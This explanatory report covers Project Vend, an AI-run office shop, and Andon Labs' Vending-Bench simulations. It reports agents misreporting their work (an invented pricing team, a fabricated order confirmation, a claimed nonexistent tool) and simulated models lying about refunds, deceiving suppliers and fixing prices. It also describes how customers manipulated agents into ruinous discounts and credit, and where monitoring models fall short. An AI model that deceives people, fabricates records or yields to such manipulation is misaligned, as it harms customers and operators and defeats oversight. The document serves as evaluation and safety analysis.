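# How Anthropic and Andon Labs tried to stop customers exploiting the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend

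## The AI-run shop and its early losses

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI agent runs a small shop in the offices of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models. An agent here is a model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. The shop's agent is a version of Claude that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Nearly all the customers are Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, built the hardware and software, and its staff restock the shelves.

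Employees soon found that they could talk Claudius into discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money in its first month. Over the rest of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it newer models, firmer instructions and better tools, and put a second AI agent in charge of it as "CEO". It is hard to establish how much those changes did to stop the giveaways, partly because the public record is small and comes mostly from the two companies.

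### From simulation to office

Andon Labs' founders had already built a simulated version of the shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a test in which a language model runs an imaginary vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. A formula determines what customers buy, so they cannot ask for a discount. For each product, another model supplies a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a figure for how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, finished its five runs with an average net worth of about $2,218, although it sold nothing in at least one of them.

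The founders then wanted to try the idea with real goods. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview of June 2026, they recalled pitching it to Anthropic, already a client, because a machine in a public place would probably attract vandals. The first version took about three days to build. They kept almost all of the Vending-Bench code but replaced the simulated sales. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold well and adjust its orders. They had not designed it to take special orders, but employees began requesting odd items over Slack, and those conversations became the main attraction. The employees also haggled constantly, which the software had not been written to handle.

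### What Claudius controlled

The original shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The AI shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (on the podcast Petersson misremembered it as 3.5). According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's first report on the experiment, Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and when to drop a product. It could also change prices directly on the checkout system, search the web for products and reply to customers.

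Claudius also kept notes on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not have fit in the model's context window. This is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. A promise that nobody had written down could therefore be missing from that text, which made it hard for Claudius to check a customer's claim about what it had said the week before.

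Claudius could not physically handle the goods, so Andon Labs' employees stocked the refrigerator and charged the shop by the hour. It also could not send real email. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Anthropic published an excerpt from the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any customer speaks to it. The excerpt tells Claudius that it owns a vending machine, that it should generate profits by stocking popular products, and that it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. It gives the capacity of the machine and the storeroom but doesn't mention discounts, refunds or bargaining.

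### How the money went

Over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME, which saw the research before publication. The early losses, and the habits that fed them, were these:

- Claudius quoted prices for special orders without first finding out what the goods would cost.
- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a surprisingly heavy metal, and colleagues took up the joke. Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss.
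- It handed out numerous discount codes to people who pressed for them on Slack.
- It let many other customers invoke those discounts to bring down a price it had already quoted.
- It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.
- It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost the whole clientele.

Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to the cubes. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article of February 2026, Lewis-Kraus puts the fall at 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was then worth something near its starting $1,000, it lost about $170 that day, which would be most of the month's net loss. Customers asked for an amusing object, and Claudius priced it too low without anyone having to deceive it.

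Customers did use persuasion to get discount codes, though it was mild. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for weaknesses, told TIME that Claudius often gave way to appeals to fairness. If one colleague had a code, it seemed unfair to refuse the next, so each code Claudius gave out strengthened the case for another.

Accounts differ on where the discount codes came from. According to Anthropic's report, Claudius issued them under pressure, whereas Lewis-Kraus writes that employees made them up and that one worker got 100% off. Both may have happened, but they need different fixes. Checking codes against a list of valid ones would stop invented codes but not those Claudius issued too readily.

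Logan Graham, who heads the red team, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one of his staff had tricked Claudius out of $200 by falsely claiming it had already promised a discount. He said such scams were frequent in the early days. The amount is about equal to the shop's net loss for its first month, but CBS News does not date the incident, and it may have happened later.

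The staff discount was a more obvious mistake. A discount for a few customers may bring in extra trade, but this one cut prices for nearly everybody, since, as one employee told Claudius, "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Taking 25% off removes all the profit on a product with a 25% margin (profit as a share of the selling price), such as a snack that costs the shop $3 and is listed at $4. Anything with a thinner margin sells at a loss.

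Claudius agreed that the employee had made an excellent point. After further discussion it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again. Anthropic does not say whether Claudius had recorded the plan in its notes, so it may have forgotten the plan, given in to customers, or both.

Claudius missed out on some money through errors of business judgment and fact that didn't involve pressure from customers or favors to them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told people to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

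### Four kinds of concession

A concession is anything of value that the shop gives a customer without owing it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second report under that title, distinguishes discounts, free items, refunds and store credits when it describes the later results. A discounted item still brings in some money, though perhaps less than it cost the shop, while a free item brings in none. A refund returns money the customer has paid, and store credit lets a customer take goods later without paying then. Some refunds are not concessions, since a shop that fails to deliver an order owes the buyer the money.

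Store credit is the easiest of these losses to underestimate, because a tally of the day's discounts and free items would miss it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers machines at several companies, describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that had cut every price to $1 for a "happy hour". When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer proposed doing this a thousand times over, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him put $1,000 of the credit towards the bill. Andon Labs counted this as a loss of $49,000, though the goods had been promised rather than delivered. The agent cancelled its happy-hour orders after someone questioned the finances.

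### Customers who enjoyed the game

Anthropic's employees are not typical shoppers. According to the company, they began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Claudius refused to sell methamphetamine or give instructions for making harmful substances, but it resisted much less when they asked for ordinary things like a lower price or a free snack. A plausible reason is that safety training teaches a model to recognize dangerous requests, and a request for a discount does not look dangerous.

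In *Project Vend*, a blog post published the same day as the first report, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he immediately thought of the model's gullibility and wondered whether Anthropic's staff could resist exploiting it. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies, and people at each usually tried several times a day to fool the agent or jailbreak it, that is, talk the model out of its rules. Andon Labs welcomed these attempts as free red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's weaknesses, but conceded that they made the tests somewhat less realistic.

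The early losses do not show what the staff of an ordinary office would have taken, because Anthropic's employees knew how such models tend to respond and treated getting a tungsten cube out of one as a shared joke. But a shop open to the public would eventually attract people who cared more about the money than the joke, and the pleas that worked on Claudius required no technical skill.

### Anthropic's diagnosis and proposed remedies

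In June 2025 Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately, including requests for discounts. Anthropic also thought that many of the mistakes came from too little scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other software that let a model work as an agent.

Each part has some support. The published prompt doesn't mention discounts, and there was no proper record of dealings with customers, both of which fit the second part. But missing rules cannot be the full explanation, because Andon Labs' August report lists giving discounts against explicit instructions among its agents' common mistakes. Petersson's recollection also points to training. He recalls that he and Backlund wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an item if five other people asked for it, but got an assistant that fetched whatever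 anyone requested.

For the near term, Anthropic proposed stronger prompts and structured reflection by the agent on how well the business was doing. It also wanted better search tools and a customer relationship management (CRM) system to keep track of customers and orders. In the longer term, it saw a possible role for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. One way to do this would be reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions and discourages selling heavy metals at a loss.

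For phase two, its name for the revised shop, Anthropic changed the prompts and tools. The company stated in December that it had not trained a new model to be a shopkeeper, and that it had not added classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's messages) or sophisticated new guardrails against jailbreaks. It did replace the underlying model, Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Any improvement in the shop may therefore be partly due to the newer models' general training, as well as to the measures designed for Claudius.

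### Timeline

The boundary between the phases is blurred, because Anthropic and Andon Labs went on altering the set-up throughout.

- 13 March to 17 April 2025: phase one, by the dates that the business magazine Inc. gives. Anthropic published its account on 27 June.
- 28 August 2025: Andon Labs released its safety report, covering seven machines and more than 500 users.
- Mid-November 2025: a three-week trial began in the newsroom of a newspaper, which told the story in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Its reporters tested an older version of Claudius and then a newer one with a CEO agent.
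- 18 December 2025: Anthropic published its report on phase two.
- June 2026: Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes.

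## Newer models and stricter instructions

An operator whose AI shopkeeper gives too much away can switch it to a different model, rewrite its instructions, or do both. These are the quickest changes because neither requires new software. In June 2025, Anthropic proposed stronger prompts and expected later models to avoid some of the mistakes because they would be more intelligent and better at handling long histories.

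### From Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5

Claudius moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, all from the middle tier of Anthropic's models, below Opus. Anthropic calls the upgrade a major change and says the newer models are smarter, but it does not attribute any specific drop in discounts or free goods to them. The caption to its chart of the shop's performance explains labels for the CRM and the new machines but none for a change of model, so readers cannot tell how profits changed after either upgrade.

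Anthropic also rewrote the instructions in light of phase one, though its December report describes the new text without printing it. The old prompt had left Claudius to work out how a profitable shop responds to requests for discounts. The new instruction that Anthropic describes most fully told Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting, and the company ranks this among its most effective changes. It also says that better prompts helped with Claudius's tendency to discount unwisely, and that more aggressive prompting fixed some of the CEO agent's odd behavior.

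Anthropic says that after all the changes, Claudius was much better at good-faith business. It found goods reliably, set prices that left a profit margin and completed sales. But it remained eager to please, and the more adversarial testers on the staff could still take advantage of it.

A newer model might well help more with honest customers than with dishonest ones. To offer a fair price on a case of soda, Claudius has to find out what the soda costs and do a little arithmetic, and a more capable model does both better. But when a customer angles for a free case, greater intelligence helps only if the model also has some inclination to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful makes it less inclined to do so.

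### A happy hour on Sonnet 4

During the $1 "happy hour", an agent sold store credit for a fiftieth of its value, which shows how little protection a newer model could give. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the first of the two models Anthropic used in phase two. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) prints the main exchanges with the customers' names changed.

The agent started the happy hour itself to drive sales, and it extended the $1 price to expensive special orders that it would have to buy in. It also treated store credit as a happy-hour product, although a shop would normally sell a dollar of credit for a dollar. Andon Labs compares the credit offer to a loan on abysmal terms, because the shop would receive $1 immediately and owe $50 in goods.

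The agent at first misunderstood Ben, as Andon Labs calls the customer who wanted a thousand of these credits. It proposed $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have lost the shop nothing. Ben asked it to do the math correctly. The agent told him he was absolutely right, multiplied $50 by 1,000, and welcomed the resulting $50,000 of credit as an incredible investment in the business. It didn't treat the total as a reason to refuse.

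The agent let Ben pay the bill from his new $50,000 credit, so by its calculation he paid no cash. It deducted $1,000 for the credit itself and $13 for his other happy-hour orders, leaving him a balance of $48,987.

Another customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said it was, for $1. It added the truck to an order that already held a $10 bundle and three tungsten cubes at $1 each, and gave the new total as $14.

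Each of these replies opened with two scores out of ten for the customer, one for trust and one for business, after a customer asked the agent to include them in all its messages. The agent gave Ben full marks on both for the deal that cost the shop $49,000. Andon Labs observes that the agent seemed far more focused on improving the scores than on making profits. The scores had an advantage over the operator's profit goal because the agent repeated them in each reply.

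When someone questioned the finances, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, estimating that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. Andon Labs does not itemize the estimate. The agent also reported a balance of about $1,001 and described Ben's purchase as a major injection of cash without which the shop risked bankruptcy. It apparently did not account for having let him pay in credit.

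The agent asked whether it should revise the pending orders, and because of its later cancellations, most of the losses were never realized. Andon Labs does not say whether the agent also cancelled Ben's remaining credit.

It also does not name the office, so the customers may not have been Anthropic's employees and the agent may not have been Claudius. The case is better evidence about Sonnet 4 in this kind of shop than about Anthropic's shop. Andon Labs also chose this example because it went so badly, and it does not show how often an agent on Sonnet 4 did anything comparable. Overall, Andon Labs reported that its agents, which ran on six different models, regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even with regular help from the staff.

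After a single question about the finances, the agent compared its costs with its revenue and found that it was close to insolvency. So Sonnet 4 could recognize a ruinous offer, but it had not checked for one while enthusiastic customers were placing orders.

### Forbidding discounts and repeating the goal

Andon Labs' agents commonly gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly banned them. The company does not say how many times this happened or which models did it, but it describes all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with people and please them.

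Checkout software can be programmed to reject any price below cost, however nicely the customer asks. A prompt that bans discounts can't guarantee this, because the language model processes the ban alongside other text, such as a customer's account of why their case is special, and can produce a reply that breaks the rule.

Andon Labs had more success with reminders. Its employees or well-meaning customers could offset the constant exploitative requests by reminding an agent of its profit goal and telling it to think hard about whether a plan was feasible. Andon Labs gives the question that ended the happy hour as its example.

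Andon Labs does not explain why a reminder would work when a standing rule had failed, but timing is probably part of the reason. The standing rule comes at the start, and dozens of customer messages may follow it. A reminder arrives during the conversation, when the agent has a particular deal to reconsider. It also gives the agent something to do, such as adding up the costs, rather than only forbidding discounts.

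The method's weakness is that somebody has to notice the trouble, and customers who are enjoying the bargains have little reason to report it. In August 2025 Andon Labs' network was small enough for its staff to follow almost every customer conversation, but this would not be practical for a large chain of shops.

A scheduled message could help stop customers from exploiting the agents. Andon Labs already sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, mainly so that the company could spot worrying aims. But an agent can promise $50,000 of credit within a few messages, long before the next daily review.

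An operator has to look at the orders to find out whether an agent is obeying a rule on discounts, because asking the agent is not a reliable check either. Petersson, posing as a worried customer, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure that prices were fair. It described a nonexistent pricing and finance team, with a compliance officer who made sure discounts were applied appropriately. When he asked for names, the agent noted in its private reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate any, then made up four names.

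Andon Labs' findings from August and Anthropic's statement in December that better prompts had helped with unwise discounts can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Andon Labs was writing about its whole network, whereas Anthropic was writing about Claudius alone, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the August report. The instructions may also have improved by telling the agent what to do, as well as by becoming firmer. Unlike "do not give discounts", "look up the cost before you quote" gives an agent a next step when a customer presses it.

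Anthropic says only that the rewritten prompts helped, and it doesn't give the number of discounts before and after the change. It also acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and fewer requests would have led to fewer discounts even under the old instructions.

### Claudius on a later Sonnet

By June 2026 Claudius was running on a newer Sonnet model, which Backlund called "the latest Sonnet" in the Latent Space interview, without giving a version number. He said Claudius was now generally better at not quoting prices too low, so it had less need of a CEO to restrain it.

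He works with the system every day, but this is only his impression, and he offered no figures. He also said that he and his colleagues skim the agents' logs, sometimes with another model's help, and probably miss some things. His remark was about low quotes, so it doesn't show whether Claudius had become any stricter about refunds or store credit, which can also lose money.

Petersson connected the change to training, saying that the assistant's habit of doing whatever anyone asked had begun to weaken in recent models, which had undergone more reinforcement learning. Anthropic had considered using the same technique to teach a model business sense. If Petersson is right, general training had started to weaken the habit without any training specific to running a shop. He and Backlund were less happy with how some models of the same generation behaved in their simulations.

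### Newer models that cheated for profit

The evidence for this comes from Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Andon Labs' original test. It is a simulation, so none of what follows happened in Anthropic's shop. A model runs a vending machine for one simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard page, *Vending-Bench 2*. In the system prompt, Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. Simulated customers can complain and ask for refunds, and some suppliers are fraudulent. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

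Claude Opus 4.6 took the test in February 2026 and finished with an average of $8,017.59, a record at the time, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of its methods alarmed Andon Labs, whose founders discussed one case on the Latent Space podcast. A customer wanted a refund for a faulty product, and the model reasoned that the time spent on emails would be worth more than the $3.50 at stake. It considered being honest, noted the risk of bad reviews, and observed that every dollar mattered. It then promised the customer the refund but never paid it. The model also deceived suppliers about its purchase history, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

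The later Claude models did not follow a steady trend:

- **Opus 4.7** earned more, an average of $10,936.76 on Andon Labs' leaderboard. Petersson judged its conduct about the same as that of Opus 4.6. Andon Labs reported lying about refunds as part of a pattern it had seen across Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview.
- **Opus 4.8** behaved better and earned less. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 28 May, the company reported that it could find none of the earlier models' deception, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, less often than they had. It did much worse on money than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.
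- **Fable 5** was a partial step back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 9 June, describes how it told a supplier, falsely, that a competing distributor had quoted less. It earned less than Opus 4.7 however much reasoning Andon Labs allowed it.
- **Opus 5** averaged $11,181.87, the highest figure for a Claude model on the leaderboard in September 2026. It made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.
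- **Opus 5.5** averaged only $9,235 over six runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, reports that it calculated false price histories to show suppliers and misled them about terms they had already agreed.

Opus 4.6 told these lies to a customer to keep the customer's money, whereas nearly all the deception Andon Labs had found in the summer of 2025 consisted of inventing something, such as the imaginary pricing team, to satisfy whoever was asking.

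Most of the faults that Andon Labs lists in Opus 4.8 have nothing to do with honesty, so its results are weak evidence that honesty costs a shop money. Opus 4.8 often left its machine nearly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more than its rivals for a Coke and did not lower the price even when sales stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the problem. At the highest reasoning effort setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it filled its context window faster and had to compress its history more than twice as often, losing details each time. It did much better at the next lower setting but still trailed Opus 4.7. Cheating didn't reliably increase earnings either, since Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 both deceived suppliers and both earned less than Opus 4.7.

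Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". In its own safety tests, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts as an agent. For example, it was more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice. A newer model can thus be more honest than its predecessor and still fall for more tricks, and a shopkeeper that believes a bogus wholesaler might well believe a customer who claims it promised him a discount.

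Petersson told Latent Space that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never behaved like the recent Claude models. By September that contrast had weakened. Andon Labs found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and that xAI's Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, well above any Claude model.

### How far the simulation applies to the shop

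The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models behaved. On Latent Space, Petersson described trying different prompts on several models. If the prompt told a model to be very aggressive and care only about profit, it became aggressive. If the prompt said that money did not count and the score depended entirely on ethics, the misconduct stopped. With prompts in between, the misconduct happened some of the time. Backlund added that a model behaved worse when told that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody.

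One reason to discount the findings is that the models often realize they are in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Petersson compared this to killing a character in a video game, which doesn't usually worry people because they trust the player to know the difference between the game and real life. But he said he would not want to bet that models can always tell the difference. He also doubted that models should do harmful things merely because they are prompted to, since many businesses will write aggressive prompts.

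The shop also differs from the simulation in more practical ways. Simulated customers could not penalize Opus 4.6 for lying about a refund, whereas an Anthropic employee could complain on Slack in front of colleagues. In at least one of the real deployments in 2025, Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand, so a customer who didn't receive one could complain to a person.

Claudius has run on Sonnet models, while most of the bad behavior comes from larger models. Andon Labs notes in its post on Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 4.5, the later of the phase-two models, gave ethical reasons for staying honest when it ran the simulated business. This is less reassuring about the shop in 2026, because Petersson said he had also seen the worrying conduct in the newer Sonnet 4.6.

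If the shopkeeper keeps money it owes customers as refunds, the shop's profits rise and its refunds fall, so a dishonest shopkeeper would look like a firmer one on both measures. An operator who rewrites the prompt to stop giveaways and protect the margin therefore needs to specify which payments the shop must still make, and to check refused refunds as well as generous ones.

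## Checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price

A shop can commit itself to a loss by quoting less than the goods will cost, even if no customer asks for a favor. If it misses a promised delivery date, the customer has a fair reason to ask for a refund or store credit. According to Anthropic, Claudius tended in phase one to answer new requests immediately, quoting prices that were too low and delivery times that were too short. For phase two, Anthropic told it to research both before quoting.

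### From request to quote

Anthropic has not published a full record of a sale made this way, but its description of the instruction and the tools implies roughly this order:

1. An employee asks for a product on Slack.
2. Claudius searches for suppliers and compares them. It can open their websites in a browser to read prices and delivery information.
3. It works out what the product will cost the shop and when it will arrive. If the product is already in stock, the inventory system displays what the shop paid for it.
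4. It adds a profit and gives the customer a price and a delivery time.

An agent that quotes a price before checking the cost may find out that the price is too low only after the customer has come to expect it, if it finds out at all. It then has to go back on its offer or sell at a loss, and an agent eager to please will tend to take the loss. Claudius priced the metal cubes without any research, and Anthropic notes that some of the items it sold below cost could have earned a high margin.

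Claudius could already search the web in phase one. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it often named prices without doing this research, so a lack of tools does not fully explain the problem. The browser made the research more useful, because a seller's own page is more likely than a list of search results to give the current price and delivery time.

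The inventory display always shows Claudius what the shop paid for goods it has already bought, so Claudius does not have to remember to look those prices up. The display cannot do this for special orders, which the shop has not bought yet, so Claudius has to estimate their purchase price from what suppliers charge.

Such estimates can be poor even after some research. An employee once asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. The CEO agent found one supplier charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. It proposed charging $0.65 a pound, the middle of the range, for 400 pounds and getting exact quotes later. If the onions had cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would have lost $60. The agents dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

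In the first version, Claudius was a single agent that had to jump between Slack threads about different orders. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs has since split the agent into branches that handle separate threads and share some memory. He presented this mainly as better customer service, but it should also make Claudius less likely to mix up the costs of two orders.

### The reported effect

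Anthropic says the research tended to raise the quoted prices and lengthen the quoted delivery times, making both more realistic. The earlier delivery estimates had been too short, so the longer ones do not mean that goods arrived later.

Anthropic gives no figure for the effect of this change alone. It does not report how many quotes fell below cost before and after, how often Claudius did the research, or how many customers lost interest when they heard the higher price. In August 2025 Andon Labs still listed over-optimistic price estimates as a common mistake among the agents in its network, but it does not say which of them, if any, had been told to research first.

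### Margins, markups and repeated discounts

Suppose a customer asks for a desk lamp that costs $60 plus $12 for shipping, so the shop will pay $72. For a 50% margin, which is the minimum the CEO agent later set, half of the selling price must be profit, so the price is $72 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $144.

A 50% markup adds half the cost to the cost, so an item that costs $72 sells for $108, a margin of only a third. An agent that applies a 50% markup instead of a 50% margin charges $108 rather than $144, which is equivalent to giving a 25% discount.

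Suppose that Claudius correctly quotes $144 and the customer then obtains three discounts of 25%, one after another:

| Stage | Price | Profit or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quote | $144.00 | $72.00 | 50% |
| First discount | $108.00 | $36.00 | 33% |
| Second discount | $81.00 | $9.00 | 11% |
| Third discount | $60.75 | −$11.25 | −19% |

The third discount takes the price below cost. If Claudius had started from the mistaken quote of $108, the second would have done so.

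Leaving out shipping is an error that is harder to notice. If an item is listed at $60 and shipping adds $12, Claudius would quote $120 based on the listed price alone, and two discounts would bring that down to $67.50. The sale would look profitable because $67.50 is more than the listed price, but the shop would lose $4.50.

A rule against selling below cost would block only the third discount in the table. The first two would still go through, and together they remove $63 of the $72 profit. To protect the margin, an operator needs a minimum price above cost.

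### Knowing the cost and holding to the price

Claudius could therefore research the lamp perfectly, quote $144, and still sell it for $60.75. The procedure ensures that Claudius knows the cost before quoting a price, but it does little to stop Claudius from giving in to requests for a lower price afterwards. Better research would not have stopped phase-one customers from applying discount codes to prices Claudius had already quoted.

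The instruction, as Anthropic describes it, applies when a new product request comes in. The company does not mention a second check when the customer starts to haggle. An operator could add one by telling the agent to recalculate the profit before agreeing to any discount. This would remind the agent of the cost, though it might still decide that a sympathetic customer deserved an exception.

Customers could manipulate Claudius more easily in long conversations. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund said that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story built up over ten or more. A quote comes early in a conversation, so the customer has time to manipulate the agent afterwards.

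In the same interview, Petersson also said that a model will know whether something is illegal or wrong if asked directly, but may not realize it when someone is tricking the model into doing it. Similarly, the happy-hour agent noticed its losses only when questioned.

The revised shop still sold at least one product below cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's product chart shows a loss of about 50% on hats with the shop's own brand name and a profit margin above 40% on stress balls. If the chart measures margin against the selling price, a hat that cost the shop $15 would have sold for about $10. Anthropic says it is not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap. They came from Clothius, the merchandise agent, and Anthropic does not say whether Clothius had the same pricing instructions as Claudius.

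An agent also can't work out what customers will pay from the cost alone. In phase one, Claudius made two pricing mistakes that researching suppliers would not have corrected. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, up from $2.50 to $2.95. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out.

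### Why a required step can work better than a goal

Claudius's phase-one prompt included an instruction to generate profits. An agent can give a discount and still see it as following this instruction, because a satisfied customer might come back and spend more. The happy-hour agent described its ruinous credit sale as an investment in the business. An instruction to look up the cost before quoting is harder to reinterpret, since the agent has either checked a supplier's price or not.

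Researching costs first also gives the model a specific number to compare its quote with, which a general goal of making money does not. A language model bases each reply on the text in its context window. If that text includes a supplier's price of $60 and a shipping charge of $12, a quote of $50 is plainly inconsistent with it.

Putting a step in the operator's instructions also means the agent does not have to remember it or write it down, because the system prompt is there in every conversation. Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but went back to offering them within days. Anthropic similarly says it "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", and describes procedures and checklists as a kind of institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes.

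This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because Anthropic changed the model and the tools during the same period and says the research tools helped a lot. Some of the improvement also came from new equipment. Certain types of tungsten cube became profitable in phase two, and Anthropic says this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

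The claim about bureaucracy is also too broad. Requiring a CEO to approve financial decisions is bureaucracy too, and Anthropic concluded that its CEO agent was not much help. Looking up a cost gives Claudius information it would otherwise lack, while approval from a second agent running on the same model doesn't necessarily add any.

### An instruction that the agent could skip

Anthropic says it prompted Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic and The Decoder both call this "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but Anthropic doesn't describe any software that would block a quote until the research was done. Claudius could presumably still skip the step, just as Andon Labs' agents sometimes ignored instructions not to give discounts.

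People in an office often follow a procedure because a colleague will refuse to process an incomplete form. Software can also enforce a procedure, but it stops only what its programmers thought to check. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent with about $1,600 that tried to buy five items at roughly $500 each. The system returned an error because the agent could not afford them. The agent then bought three, which left it with about $100. Petersson considered this a terrible decision.

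Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, suggested that an operator who mainly wanted profits should replace the open-ended agent with a more structured workflow and give it only the information it needs. Petersson agreed that a fixed list of permitted products would remove much of the need for online research. He would also have the agent keep restocking products that sell reliably and reserve a few slots in the machine for experiments. Backlund thought a constrained workflow could achieve quite a lot but would not be enough on its own, because the real world is messy.

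Anthropic's shop illustrates his point. Its most popular feature was that employees could ask for almost anything, and nobody can list the cost of every possible request in advance. Claudius also negotiates in ordinary text, so it could type a lower price into Slack even if a program had calculated the correct one. A lock on prices would have to apply at the point of payment, where software can compare the amount charged with the recorded cost.

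### What to look for in the logs

Without such a lock, an operator has to check whether the agent is doing the research. For a sample of quotes, the logs should contain:

- a use of the research tools before the first message that gives the customer a price;
- a supplier's price for the right product and quantity, including shipping;
- a quote that covers this cost plus the intended margin, with a delivery time no shorter than the supplier's;
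- any later reduction in the price, and the profit that remained after it;
- the amount the shop eventually paid and the date the goods arrived.

The final item would reveal research that was out of date or careless even though the agent had gone through the motions.

The operator should take these facts from the software's own record of the agent's actions. Andon Labs describes another invention like the imaginary pricing team, in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When Backlund questioned it, the agent gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. Even when he threatened to shut the system down, the agent only offered to stop using the tool.

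Written evidence can be false too. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent had assured a customer that an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent wrote one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it as proof. Lichtenberg reported that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a June 2026 conference, was overwhelmed by dozens of simultaneous requests and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. An agent that is supposed to research a price could also falsely record that it had done so.

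Andon Labs' founders find Slack convenient for following their agents, but a Slack thread may contain a quote without the research behind it. The company also uses other AI models to monitor the agents. To save money, it has these models read short, overlapping stretches of activity, and it acknowledges that they often cannot tell whether a statement is true. A stretch might include a quote but not the research the agent had done earlier. The company's periodic reviews, in which a reasoning model reads much longer stretches, are better suited to checking whether the agent did its research before quoting. A simple program could confirm that a search came before a quote, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether the agent had looked up the right product.

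## Customer records, payment in advance and human approval of purchases

Price research does not protect the shop from customers who invent an earlier promise or never pay for an order. For phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius the customer record system (CRM) that the company had proposed in June 2025 and a tool for collecting payment before buying goods. Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled simultaneous conversations. As of December 2025, Claudius still had to go through a person to buy anything for Anthropic's offices.

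### Checking a customer's story against the records

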